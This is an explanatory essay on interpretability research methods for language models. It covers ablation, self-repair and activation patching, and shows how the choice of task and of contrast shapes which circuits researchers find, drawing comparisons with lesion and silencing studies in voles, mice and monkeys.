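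The obvious remedy is to ablate components in combination, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 156 attention heads and MLP blocks in total, which form 12,090 pairs and 620,620 triples. A larger model has far more, and a behavior might have four backups instead of one, which would require ablating larger groups.

Some lesion researchers use game theory to divide the credit among parts, as in *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping*. The standard method, the *Shapley value*, averages what each part contributes when the parts are added back in every possible order. Here A and B each contribute 4 if added first and 0 if added second, so each gets a value of 2, which is better than the 0 each gets from single ablations. However, two components that each independently add 2 to the score would get the same values, so telling whether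 parts are redundant still requires looking at the individual results.

The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the circuits that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on lesion techniques in animals, permanently destroying only one of them causes temporary problems with rapid eye movements, while destroying both causes lasting problems.

Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, studied a more complicated case. Their mice felt the position of a pole, waited, and then licked left or right to report it. During the wait, neurons in the premotor cortex on both sides already signaled the coming lick. There were three possible explanations: each side might maintain its plan alone, both might hold copies that can replace each other, or each might depend on the other to keep the plan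 going. The published data cover 91 recording sessions with 19 mice. The researchers silenced the cortex with light in 12 of the mice and used the other 7 to study the effect of cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers connecting the two halves of the brain.

When the researchers silenced one side, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned lick. When they silenced both sides, the plan did not come back, so a side silenced alone must have recovered it from the other. Yet each side could still maintain a plan after the researchers cut the callosum, which connects them. It took all three interventions to show that either side can hold the plan alone and that the connection lets one side restore the other.

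In a follow-up study, *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) silenced one side in 27 mice and found that correct choices fell only from 83.9 to 77.3 percent, which suggests that a behavioral score alone would have shown little. Redundancy also varied between mice. In some, each side kept the plan while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side wiped out the plan on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left. These mice had been feeling the pole with their right whiskers, which send their signals to the left side of the brain. When Chen and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the asymmetry reversed, so whether a part is redundant can depend on the task.

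In normal trials, both sides carried information about the choice, even in the mice where one side depended on the other. So finding the same information in two places in a brain or network doesn't show that either place can function without the other.

### Compensation within a single run

The backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit are an example of redundancy in a neural network. This kind of compensation within the same run is now called *self-repair*, and for a few years researchers mainly studied how common it is.

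McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether Chinchilla 7B, a language model from Google DeepMind, compensates when a layer is ablated. Using prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", they compared each layer's direct effect on the model's preferred answer with the damage from ablating that layer. For most prompts and layers, the damage was smaller than the direct effect. It would be expected to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also upset later layers. In one example, when they ablated the attention heads in layer 18, those in layer 20 contributed more to the answer. The effect is named after the mythical Hydra, which grew new heads when one was cut off, though the model's compensation was only partial.

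Training a network with *dropout*, which randomly switches units off, would favor backup components. Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

Rushing and Nanda then tested individual heads in several families of models, using ordinary text instead of a special set of prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in many heads in later layers, but it was usually incomplete and varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the model did better without the head. They attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to LayerNorm, but regard this figure as rough.

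They also found that the backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. "Backup" describes what these heads do on IOI prompts, and a researcher who had started with other prompts might have called them name movers.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what self-repair means for circuit discovery, because researchers only have to decide whether a component matters, and the most important components have effects too large for partial compensation to hide. If a head contributes 2.0 logits and self-repair masks 60 percent of that, ablating it still shows an effect of 0.8, far more than a head that contributes 0.05. They expect errors with borderline components, and they warn that compensation may be complete on some narrow sets of prompts. The second warning is more serious than they make it sound, because researchers have discovered most circuits using narrow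 sets of prompts.

Brains compensate too, but often over days or months. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes songbirds that lost their normal song for 30 to 90 days after researchers permanently muted many inhibitory neurons in HVC. The birds eventually sang almost as before, although some HVC activity remained abnormal. A neuroscientist who tests such a bird after its song recovers is studying a reorganized brain. Network researchers avoid this problem. They also don't need control injections to check where the damage occurred, or have to exclude seven of eleven subjects because the lesion was too small. But these advantages don't help with redundancy or downstream disruption.

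### Backups and counterweights

Ablating a component can lower a logit less than expected even if no other component has taken over its role. In Chinchilla 7B, the late MLP layers normally lowered the logit of the preferred answer, and after an ablation they lowered it less. Rushing and Nanda describe how this works. Suppose an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7, which leaves 0.3. Ablating the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3, although nothing has replaced the early component.

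Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair has a single explanation. Ahmad and colleagues propose one, which is that the opposing push was there all along and varies in proportion to the signal it opposes. In each of their four models, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the true-or-false judgment. The researchers varied the dose of these core neurons and measured how much each of a set of later units supported the correct answer. They describe the relation as a straight line:

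support = own + γ × λ

Here "own" is what the later unit contributes when the core signal is neutral, and γ is a fixed number for that unit. With made-up values of 0.5 for own and −1.5 for γ, the unit contributes −1.0 in the normal run (λ = 1), −0.25 at half the dose, and 0.5 when the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call a unit with a negative γ a *counterweight*. A true backup, which switches on only after a loss, would stay at −1.0 as the signal began to weaken and then rise. A single ablation can't distinguish the two because it measures the unit's contribution at only one other value of λ.

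Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of these were counterweights. The lines also predicted the results at two intermediate doses not used to fit them, with a typical error of about 9 percent of the unit's range. In the IOI circuit, the law held for seven of the ten heads the method could test, and all seven were counterweights. So what looked like backup behavior in 2022 may largely have been the release of opposition that was already active in the normal run.

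This is strong evidence that some self-repair works this way, but the four larger models were tested on only one task, which had a one-word answer. The researchers had also selected units whose weights relate to words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30 percent. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because ablating a whole head usually shortens the residual stream, while replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on a partner statement may not.

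### From relevance to role

Self-repair and disruption downstream both make the size of a deficit an unreliable measure of a part's importance. Neuroscientists have asked whether a pattern of deficits is more reliable. The classic pattern is a *double dissociation*, in which, for example, damage to area A impairs reading but not face recognition, and damage to area B does the reverse. Many textbooks treat this as good evidence that the two areas have different functions.

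In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They tracked how the loss of activity spread, then applied the conventional types of inference to the results. Every type, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures.

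Two brain areas can show a perfect double dissociation even if neither performs the tasks being tested. Suppose area C carries out reading and area D carries out face recognition, but C needs steady excitation from area A, and D needs it from area B. Damage to A then stops only reading, and damage to B stops only face recognition. Researchers can produce the same pattern in neural networks by ablating one task's circuit and testing another task.

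Young and colleagues also worked out in detail which structures contributed to which functions in a small network that turns toward objects, stops doing so after a lesion, and can paradoxically recover, as when a second lesion undoes the effect of the first. Their formal framework requires knowledge of the network's connections, which language model researchers have, though Young and colleagues say this knowledge is not enough. In *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) similarly warn that such manipulations are hard to interpret when a function is spread over a large network.

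Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on both fields in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* to separate *causal relevance* from *causal role*. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behavior. Its causal role is the operation it performs, and several roles can be compatible with the same deficit. Nif is causally relevant to the song on the day of the injection, but this does not show whether it supplies the melody or only the excitation.

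This distinction is one of five principles from Hu and colleagues, who also note that every result depends partly on how researchers obtained it. They want researchers to treat their choice of unit, such as a neuron, a head or a circuit, as a hypothesis that could be wrong, and to check whether the network uses the information they can read from its activations. Once researchers know what individual components do, they should find out how those roles depend on one another, as Li and colleagues did with the two halves of the brain. Finally, they should look for what stays the same across prompts, training runs and models, and reconsider the unit if necessary. Tigges and colleagues, for example, found the algorithm more stable than the individual heads.

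A study can cover some of these steps and leave the rest to other studies. The advice would be familiar to neuroscientists, but it helps identify what a circuit paper has left out. For example, an ablation on its own tests whether a component is relevant and little else.

### Interventions that separate rival roles

To get from relevance to role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a component might perform and working out what else would then have to be true. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain head matters for the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The head might carry the name of the answer, or it might only supply a constant that later layers need. It might also carry the name alongside another head that could do so alone. The three possibilities predict different results:

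| What the head does | Set to zero | Set to its average | Activation from a prompt with the answer "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies a constant | Score falls | Little change | Little change |
| Carries the name | Score falls | Score falls | Model shifts toward "John" |
| Carries the name, as does another head | Little change | Little change | Model shifts partly toward "John" |

For the last column, the researcher could use the same sentence with Mary as the one who gives the drink. This swap is more informative than a removal because it inserts a specific wrong answer. If the head carries the name, the model should give that answer. If a second head also carries the name, the two heads now carry different names, which exposes a redundancy that single ablations miss. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues used the same logic when they swapped Texas for California.

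The table is idealized. A real head may combine roles, for example by supplying a constant and carrying part of the name. A swap can also take a model off-distribution if the inserted activation clashes with the rest of the run. Partial doses help with this and can also distinguish a backup from a counterweight.

Backups may be easier to find after removing the components they could replace. Ahmad and colleagues mention concurrent work by Gong and colleagues, who first remove the main set of components and then look for others whose ablation does more damage than before. In the example with A and B, the damage from removing B rises from 0 to 4 once A is gone.

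Researchers can also check where in the network an effect appears. In Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, the S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to "John". If that is their role, ablating them should increase this attention and so weaken the model's preference for "Mary". The duplicate token heads, which come earlier, should behave exactly as before, and the name movers should still copy whichever name they attend to. If the score fell but the name movers' attention stayed the same, the S-inhibition heads would still be relevant to IOI, but the account of what they do would be wrong.

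## How the choice of task and comparison shapes the result

The same intervention can give opposite results when researchers change the task. One example comes from prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting bonds with their mates. Researchers had long believed that these bonds depend on *oxytocin*, a hormone also involved in nursing. Extra oxytocin made voles bond, and drugs that block its receptor, the protein through which it acts on cells, stopped them from bonding.

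Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, used gene editing to breed *knockout* voles, which have no working oxytocin receptor. They housed each test vole with an unfamiliar normal vole of the opposite sex for seven days, then let it choose between its partner and a stranger. They tethered the partner and the stranger, left the test vole free to move, and measured how long it huddled with each. Knockout voles from three separately edited lines preferred their partners about as much as normal voles did. Two of the lines had fairly large groups, with 27 normal and 27 knockout males in one comparison.

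The same laboratory then looked for conditions under which the preference would weaken. Froemke reports that knockout voles had no deficit after five days together (the 2023 paper gives seven) but a clear one after only six hours. eLife rated the evidence in the follow-up, *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles*, as solid but said a larger sample would have helped.

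Both results concern the preference for a partner over a stranger in voles without the receptor, and they differ mainly in how long the animals had lived together. So we have to specify that time before we can answer whether voles need the receptor to bond. Perhaps voles without it bond more slowly. Or an early preference and a settled bond may depend on different processes, only one of which uses the receptor. Two durations are too few to decide between these explanations.

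The choice of score also affected the result. Bonded voles usually attack strangers, but males in one knockout line did not attack strangers significantly more than they attacked their partners, though there were only eight males. A later study tested friendships instead of mating. According to The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders fortifying their friendships*, females without the receptor struggled to make friends with other females and quickly lost track of them in a group. Sanders writes for UC Berkeley that these were the same knockout voles as in 2023.

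Froemke concludes that the 2023 study neither tested nor showed that voles can bond socially without the receptor, because a preference test captures only one or a few aspects of social bonding. He doesn't want to abandon such tests, since a laboratory can't study a bond in all its complexity. But he thinks researchers should stay uncomfortable about the difference between what the test measures and the bonding they want to understand.

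### Three tasks in one maze

In *Task-Dependent Changes in the Large-Scale Dynamics and Necessity of Cortical Regions*, Pinto, Rajan and colleagues (2019) changed what mice had to work out while keeping their surroundings and movements nearly the same. The mice ran through a virtual T-shaped maze and turned left or right at the end for a reward.

In the accumulating-towers task, towers appeared briefly on either side along the first two meters. After another meter, the mouse had to turn toward the side where more had appeared. The visually guided task used the same maze and towers, but a tall marker in the rewarded arm was visible from the start, so the mouse could ignore the towers. The memory-guided task had no towers, only a distant marker that disappeared for the last meter.

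The researchers silenced 29 sites across the upper surface of the cortex, one at a time and on both sides of the brain, by shining a laser through the skulls of mice whose inhibitory neurons respond to light.

| Task | What the mouse has to do | Correct choices without silencing | Sites where silencing hurt performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visually guided | Run to a visible marker | 92.7% | Visual areas and, less so, premotor cortex |
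| Memory-guided | Remember where the marker was | 73.2% | All 29 |
| Accumulating towers | Compare the towers and remember the result | 69.3% | All 29 |

Earlier studies of simple decisions, like the one in the visually guided task, had generally found that only a few areas of the cortex were needed. Pinto and colleagues found the same with that task. If they had tested only that task, they would have had no reason to suspect that a slightly different maze would involve all 29 sites.

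Light alone can't explain the result, because the laser had no significant effect on mice without the light-sensitive protein. Difficulty is a more serious concern, because silencing had larger effects on harder tasks (a correlation of 0.88). The two demanding tasks may simply be easier to disrupt. Pinto and colleagues tested this by weakening the laser during the towers task. If that task needed the same few areas as the visually guided task and were only more sensitive to disruption, a weak enough laser should have affected just those areas. But even at the lowest power, the map of effects did not resemble the one from the visually guided task. This rules out the simplest explanation based on difficulty, though none of the three tasks was both easy and dependent on memory.

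A task's difficulty also affects how harmful silencing appears. To compare tasks, Pinto and colleagues rescaled performance during silencing so that 0 was chance (50 percent correct) and 100 was normal performance. Suppose silencing a site lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points on two tasks. On the visually guided task, accuracy falls from 92.7 to 82.7 percent, which gives a score of 77 (32.7/42.7 of the normal margin over chance). On the harder towers task, accuracy falls from 69.3 to 59.3 percent, which gives a score of 48. Neither the raw drop nor the rescaled one is obviously the correct measure.

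The type of error also varied. In the towers task, silencing frontal sites made mice favor one side, and the side differed from mouse to mouse. In the memory-guided task, this bias was strongest when the silenced sites were farther back and closer to the midline. A single site could therefore contribute differently to two tasks that both depended on it.

Pinto and colleagues also trained an artificial network, divided into modules as the cortex is, to do both the visually guided task and the towers task with one set of connection strengths. They argue from this model that a difference in computation could explain their findings without any change in wiring. A difference in computation could well have the same effect in a language model, whose weights stay fixed from one prompt to the next.

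### When training changes which area matters

A brain area can also stop being necessary for a task that hasn't changed. *Structure and Function Come Unglued in the Visual Cortex* (Wallisch and Movshon, 2008) describes an experiment by Chowdhury and DeAngelis on the middle temporal area (MT) of the monkey visual cortex. MT is best known for its role in seeing motion, but its neurons also respond to depth.

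The monkeys first learned a coarse task. They saw a cloud of dots, some of which formed a flat surface, and had to decide whether the surface was nearer or farther than the point they were looking at. When Chowdhury and DeAngelis silenced MT with muscimol, the monkeys got worse at this task. The same monkeys then learned a fine task, in which they judged whether a circle of dots was in front of or behind the ring around it. After this training, silencing MT impaired neither task, even though recordings showed that MT neurons responded as they had before.

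Chowdhury and DeAngelis suggest that MT's signals were too unreliable for the fine task, so the brain areas that make the decision began to use better signals from elsewhere and kept using them when the coarse task came back. Wallisch and Movshon add that MT may have mattered at first only because the monkeys had also been learning to judge motion, which engages MT. Monkeys that started on a different task might never have used MT for depth.

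In people, too, training can change which brain areas a task depends on. *fMRI Activity in Posterior Parietal Cortex Relates to the Perceptual Use of Binocular Disparity* describes a study in which Chang and colleagues disrupted brain areas with magnetic pulses. Before training on a fine task, pulses to the posterior parietal cortex affected performance on a coarse one. After training, those pulses had no effect, but pulses to another visual area, LO, did. Liu and Pack, at McGill University, found that even MT could be either critical or unimportant, depending on how they had trained their subjects.

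These results make the maze study harder to interpret, because mice that learn different tasks also have different training histories. Network researchers can avoid this problem by running every test on one saved copy of the weights, but it returns when a developer trains the model further. A circuit found in a base model may no longer be necessary in the chat model made from it, even if the circuit's heads respond to the prompt exactly as before.

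### Cognitive subtraction

Researchers who scan healthy people can't remove a part of the brain, so they usually compare two tasks. In *cognitive subtraction*, a participant does the task of interest and a control task that is supposed to lack just one step, and the researchers subtract the activity during the control task from the activity during the task of interest. The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders used the same idea in the 1860s to estimate how long mental steps take, by subtracting reaction times.

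Suppose participants see the word "hammer" and say a fitting verb, such as "hit". In the control task, they only read "hammer" aloud. If a brain area's activity is 14 in the first task and 10 in the second, the researcher attributes the difference of 4 to finding the verb. Areas that are equally active in both tasks, such as those that recognize letters or move the tongue, do not show up in the result.

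This works only if adding a step leaves the other steps unchanged, an assumption called *pure insertion*. The assumption may easily be false here, because someone who needs a verb for "hammer" is likely to think harder about the word's meaning while reading it. Part of the 4 would then come from reading the word differently. Friston and colleagues made this objection in *The Trouble with Cognitive Subtraction* (1996), arguing that steps in the brain interact and that researchers should measure the interaction.

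Researchers can test whether one step in a task changes the effect of another by varying the two steps separately. Suppose the activity of a visual area is 10 when people look at meaningless shapes and 12 when they look at objects. When they also have to name the shape's color or the object, the activity rises to 11 for shapes and 18 for objects. Recognizing an object then adds 2 when people only look and 7 when they also name. A researcher who had only compared naming objects with looking at them would have found a difference of 6 and attributed all of it to naming.

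It is also hard to build a control task that lacks only one step. Pinto and colleagues included the memory-guided task because it has a delay but no towers to compare. However, they acknowledge that removing the towers also made the maze less visually striking. This may partly explain why mice found the task almost as hard as the one with towers.

Another weakness of subtraction is that a brain area can be active during a task without being necessary for it. Pinto and colleagues saw activity build up across the cortex during the visually guided task as well, although few of the areas were necessary for it. After fine training, the monkeys' MT neurons still carried information about depth, but the monkeys' decisions no longer depended on it.

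### One label, several protocols

Even if each laboratory designs its comparison well, the results may not fit together. The philosopher Jacqueline Sullivan's *The multiplicity of experimental protocols* (2009) examines research on learning and memory, where laboratories often use the same term for what they study but train animals differently, wait for different lengths of time and score different responses. Sullivan argues that they may be studying different phenomena. A shared label is not enough reason to combine their findings into one explanation, which some philosophers assumed neuroscientists were doing.

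"Pair bonding" in voles could be such a label. If one laboratory tested its voles after six hours and another after a week, they might argue for years about whether the receptor is necessary, even though both had reported their results correctly. Drug studies also differ from knockout studies, because a drug briefly blocks the receptor in a brain that developed with it, whereas a knockout vole never had the receptor.

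But different protocols don't always lead to different results. Berendzen and colleagues tested two of their knockout lines in a branched set of chambers and the third in a straight one, and the voles preferred their partners in both. Cage shape evidently mattered little, although time together mattered a great deal, and researchers could only learn this by testing. If every change of protocol counted as a new phenomenon, no finding would apply outside the experiment that produced it. It seems more useful to hypothesize that two protocols measure the same thing, then test this by changing one detail at a time.

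### A pair of prompts is also a contrast

In activation patching, the clean prompt can be understood as the task of interest and the corrupted prompt as the control. If a component has the same activation in both runs, patching it changes nothing, so it gets a score of zero even if the model can't do the task without it.

The clean prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" has two obvious corruptions. One replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer. The other replaces it with a third name, such as "David", so that no name repeats and neither "Mary" nor "John" is the right answer.

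A made-up model shows how much depends on this choice. It has two components. The *flag* is 1 if a name repeats and 0 if not. The *pointer* is +1 if the repeated name is John, −1 if it is Mary, and 0 if no name repeats. Later layers multiply the two:

logit difference = 3.5 × flag × pointer

On the clean prompt, the difference is 3.5 × 1 × 1 = 3.5, in favor of "Mary". The researcher now runs the clean prompt and replaces one component's activation with its value from a corrupted prompt:

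| Corrupted prompt | Logit difference on that prompt | Clean run with its flag | Clean run with its pointer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… Mary gave a drink to" | −3.5 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| "… David gave a drink to" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the swapped name, the flag appears irrelevant and the pointer appears to account for the whole effect. With the third name, both appear essential. The model is the same, and neither experiment contains a mistake. The results differ because the swap shows how the model distinguishes one repeated name from another, while the third name shows how it distinguishes repetition from no repetition.

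Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences without a repeated name, so their circuit describes what GPT-2 small does only when a name is repeated. Both kinds of sentence require the model to process English grammar and to predict a person after "gave a drink to". The circuit excludes, by design, any of this processing that is the same for both.

The score, a logit difference, is also a subtraction, so a component that raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" by the same amount has no effect on it. Such a component might be the reason the model names a person at all instead of continuing with "the".

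### Where the parallel with subtraction breaks down

Patching avoids one of the main problems with subtraction because it measures an effect on the output. Subtraction can pick out an area that is more active during one task but doesn't contribute to it. In patching, a component whose activation differs between two prompts gets a score of zero if nothing downstream uses the difference. After fine training, the monkeys' MT would have looked important in a comparison of activity but unimportant in a patching experiment.

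Patching also detects differences that a simple subtraction would miss. A name mover head may be just as active when it copies "John" as when it copies "Mary", so subtracting total activity in one case from the other would leave nothing. Patching transfers the whole vector, including the information about which name it encodes.

The assumption of pure insertion is easier to check in a language model than in a person. A person who knows a harder task is coming may read even the first word differently. GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so its activations for "When Mary and John went to the store," are identical whether the next word is "John", "Mary" or "David". Any difference has to begin at the changed word, and researchers can trace it from there.

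But from that word on, steps can interact in a network as they do in a brain. In the made-up model, the third name lowers the logit difference by 3.5, but patching either the flag or the pointer alone also lowers it by 3.5, so the separate effects add up to twice the total. Patching in the other direction gives a different result. If the researcher runs the prompt about David and inserts only the clean flag, the logit difference is 3.5 × 1 × 0 = 0, and inserting only the clean pointer also gives 0. The researcher must insert both to restore the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, compare such cases to an AND gate, which needs both of its inputs. A researcher can detect the interaction by patching components singly and in pairs, much as Friston and colleagues recommended varying two steps separately.

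### Random noise, replaced words and the choice of score

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2024), Zhang and Nanda compared common ways of patching. Influential earlier work on factual recall had corrupted prompts by adding random noise to the vectors that encode the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower". Another method replaces the subject with a similar one, such as "Colosseum". Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods could identify different components as important. They preferred replacing words because noise can push the model's activations outside their normal distribution.

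The methods also make different comparisons. Suppose a component detects that the subject is a famous landmark, but not which one. Noise destroys this information, so the component can get a high score. If the Colosseum replaces the Eiffel Tower, the information is the same in both runs and the component scores zero. We should therefore expect some disagreement between the methods even if noise had no unnatural side effects.

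Zhang and Nanda also found that the score affects what researchers discover, and that the probability of the right answer can hide components that work against that answer. A simplified calculation, in which the model assigns probability only to the two names, shows why. On the prompt where Mary repeats, the logit difference is −3.5 and "Mary" has a probability of about 3 percent. If patching a component lowers the difference by another 1, the probability falls to about 1 percent, a change that is easy to overlook. On the prompt about David, the difference starts at 0 and the probability at 50 percent, so the same drop in the difference lowers the probability to 27 percent. Zhang and Nanda generally recommend the logit difference, which falls by 1 in both cases.

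The choice of corruption also matters for automated methods such as ACDC, and it determines how strong the intervention is. On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, a swapped name would move the signal to about −1, the value for the opposite answer, while a third name would bring it closer to 0. Hu and colleagues cite Zhang and Nanda's result as an example of how findings depend on measurement. Using the recommended settings makes studies easier to compare, but which contrast a researcher should use still depends on the question.

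### What better tasks can do

Judging by the made-up model, it is worth running both corruptions. A component that matters only under the third-name corruption probably registers repetition, while one that matters under both probably registers which name repeats. More contrasts can narrow this down further. In the prompts so far, the pointer could store either the repeated name itself ("John") or its position ("the second of the two names"), because the two always change together when only the later name changes.

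Two more prompts separate them. One reverses the order of the first two names, which changes the position of "John" but not the right answer. The other keeps the order and changes both names. The researcher runs the original prompt and inserts the pointer's activation from each:

| Prompt that supplies the activation | If the pointer stores a position | If the pointer stores a name |
|---|---|---|
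| "When John and Mary went …, John gave …" | Model switches to "John" | Little change |
| "When Anna and Peter went …, Peter gave …" | Little change | Preference for "Mary" fades |

Wang and colleagues used prompts of this kind to show that the S-inhibition heads carry both types of information and that position has the larger effect, which a single pair of prompts could not have shown.

Controls help rule out less interesting explanations. Pinto and colleagues also shone their laser at mice it could not affect. Similarly, a network researcher could change a word that should make no difference to the task, such as "store" to "park", and patch a component from that prompt. If this shifts the logit difference by 0.3, then a shift of 0.3 when patching the same component from the real corruption is no evidence that it helps find the indirect object.

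Froemke asks for fine control over a few key variables, tied to an objective outcome. For the voles, this could mean testing separate groups after six hours, one day, two days and so on, to find out when the deficit disappears. If it shrank gradually, slower bonding would be a good explanation, whereas a sudden change might point to a second process. In the towers task, the difference between the two sides already varies from trial to trial. In IOI, researchers could increase the number of words between the two mentions of John and see which components respond. Changing a variable in steps can show whether its effect is gradual, which a comparison of "present" and "absent" can't.

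Researchers can sometimes build a task around a single operation, as Jonas and Kording recommended after their chip study. To study how a model detects repetition, a researcher could use lists of unrelated words in which one word occurs twice. These prompts don't involve giving, a recipient or a choice between two people. Froemke defends simple laboratory tasks on similar grounds. When researchers pair a tone with a shock to an animal's foot, the response is robust and well studied, which makes it a good way to test a specific mechanism, even though it isn't clear what natural behavior they are modeling.

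A component that detects repeated words in lists may play no part when the model processes sentences about Mary and John. To test this, the researcher would have to return to those sentences, replace the component's activation with its activation from a prompt without a repeated name, and check whether the model loses its preference for "Mary".

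## Whether a task has a circuit of its own

Researchers who write about "the IOI circuit" imply that GPT-2 small uses the same parts for every IOI prompt, and that those parts contribute more to IOI than to other tasks. A high faithfulness score supports neither assumption. The parts could differ from prompt to prompt, or they could serve many tasks, like the transistors that only seemed specific to Donkey Kong. Several groups tested these assumptions in 2026.

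Most automated methods can't return two circuits for one task, even if the model uses two. They score every edge on every prompt, average the scores over the dataset, and keep the edges with the highest averages. Suppose edge A scores 1.0 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, and edge B does the reverse. Both average 0.5, so both probably end up in the circuit, which doesn't show that the model never uses them together. If only one prompt in twenty depends on B, its average is 0.05 and the method may leave it out, although the model needs it for those prompts.

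### Two tasks in one dataset

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed two tasks to see what the usual workflow would return. One was addition, with prompts like "10 + 50 =". The other was *entity binding*, in which the model has to match each object to its container. For example, the right answer after "The coin is in box A, the ring is in box B. Box A contains the" is "coin".

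They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and kept the top 5 percent of the model's edges for each circuit. Then they ran *transfer tests*, which evaluate a circuit on a different set of inputs from the one used to find it.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
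| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The negative value means that the addition circuit did worse on entity binding than the fully ablated network. The model evidently handles the two tasks in different ways, yet the circuit found on the mixed dataset did at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28 percent were in both single-task circuits, 15 percent only in the addition circuit, 55 percent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 percent in neither, so the method had mostly combined two circuits. A researcher who saw only the mixed dataset and the high scores might have spent months looking for a single algorithm that performs both tasks.

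Circuit size probably helps explain this. Llama-3.1-8B has on the order of a million edges, so a circuit limited to 5 percent of them can contain tens of thousands, which may be enough for several mechanisms.

### Variants of the same task

Nobody would mix prompts about addition and boxes by accident, but prompts for a single task can also differ a lot. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks: addition, entity binding, IOI and *sequence completion*, in which the model continues a sequence it has already seen once. The variants differed in wording (active or passive sentences), complexity (two people or three) or subject matter (names or single letters), but the rule for the right answer stayed the same within each task.

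For each pair of variants, they found a circuit on one and tested it on the other, in both directions. They counted a transfer as failed if the borrowed circuit was less faithful than the variant's own circuit by more than chance differences between test prompts could explain. Across three models this gave 136 pairs:

| Task | Both directions transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
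| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence that one task can involve different mechanisms, because in each pair neither variant's circuit accounts for what the model does on the other. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one variant's mechanism might include the other's, or the two might partly overlap. Some of these failures were large. In the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

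The totals don't show what share of all tasks have several mechanisms, because 101 of the 136 pairs come from entity binding, which had the most variants. Some of the 86 failures may also be minor, since any detectable shortfall counts as a failure, however small. Sequence completion transferred every time, so changing the surface of a prompt doesn't always change the mechanism.

### Grouping prompts before looking for circuits

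Rai and colleagues propose to sort the prompts first and then run an ordinary discovery method on each group. They score every edge on each prompt separately and note which edges account for 99 percent of the total. To group prompts that depend on similar edges, they compress each prompt's list of edges to 20 numbers and apply *k-means*, a standard algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. The algorithm receives no information about which task or variant a prompt came from.

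On a mixture of IOI and sequence completion prompts in GPT-2 small, this produced seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits for the IOI groups scored well on IOI and close to zero on nearly all sequence prompts, and the circuits for the sequence groups did the reverse. When the researchers divided the prompts at random instead, every group contained prompts from both tasks and every circuit worked on both.

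The method was less successful within a single task. It largely separated the prompts in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of these, the new circuits each covered a different variant, and a fifth showed this pattern more weakly. Random grouping produced a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. The researchers also had to set the number of groups themselves, because the automatic criterion split these datasets too finely. Someone studying a new task wouldn't know what number to set.

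The clusters are therefore best treated as hypotheses, which is how Rai and colleagues describe them. A researcher would still have to find out what the prompts in a group have in common and test whether the circuits do different things.

### Different edges, same computation

Circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) kept the task fixed and varied only how common the words were. Each prompt was a meaningless list of words in which a five-word sequence occurred twice. After the second occurrence, the model had to produce the word that followed the first occurrence.

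They drew the words from four *frequency bands*, from fairly rare to very common in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed the bands in natural proportions. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. This produced 75 circuits.

To compare circuits, they used the *Jaccard index*, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 have an index of 50/150, or 0.33. In the largest model, the index averaged 0.385 for circuits from the same band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. The difference was small, but a similar one appeared in all five models and was too consistent to be chance. In the four larger models, the circuits for rarer words were also bigger. Someone who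 compared only the edges could have reported that these models have a special circuit for rare words.

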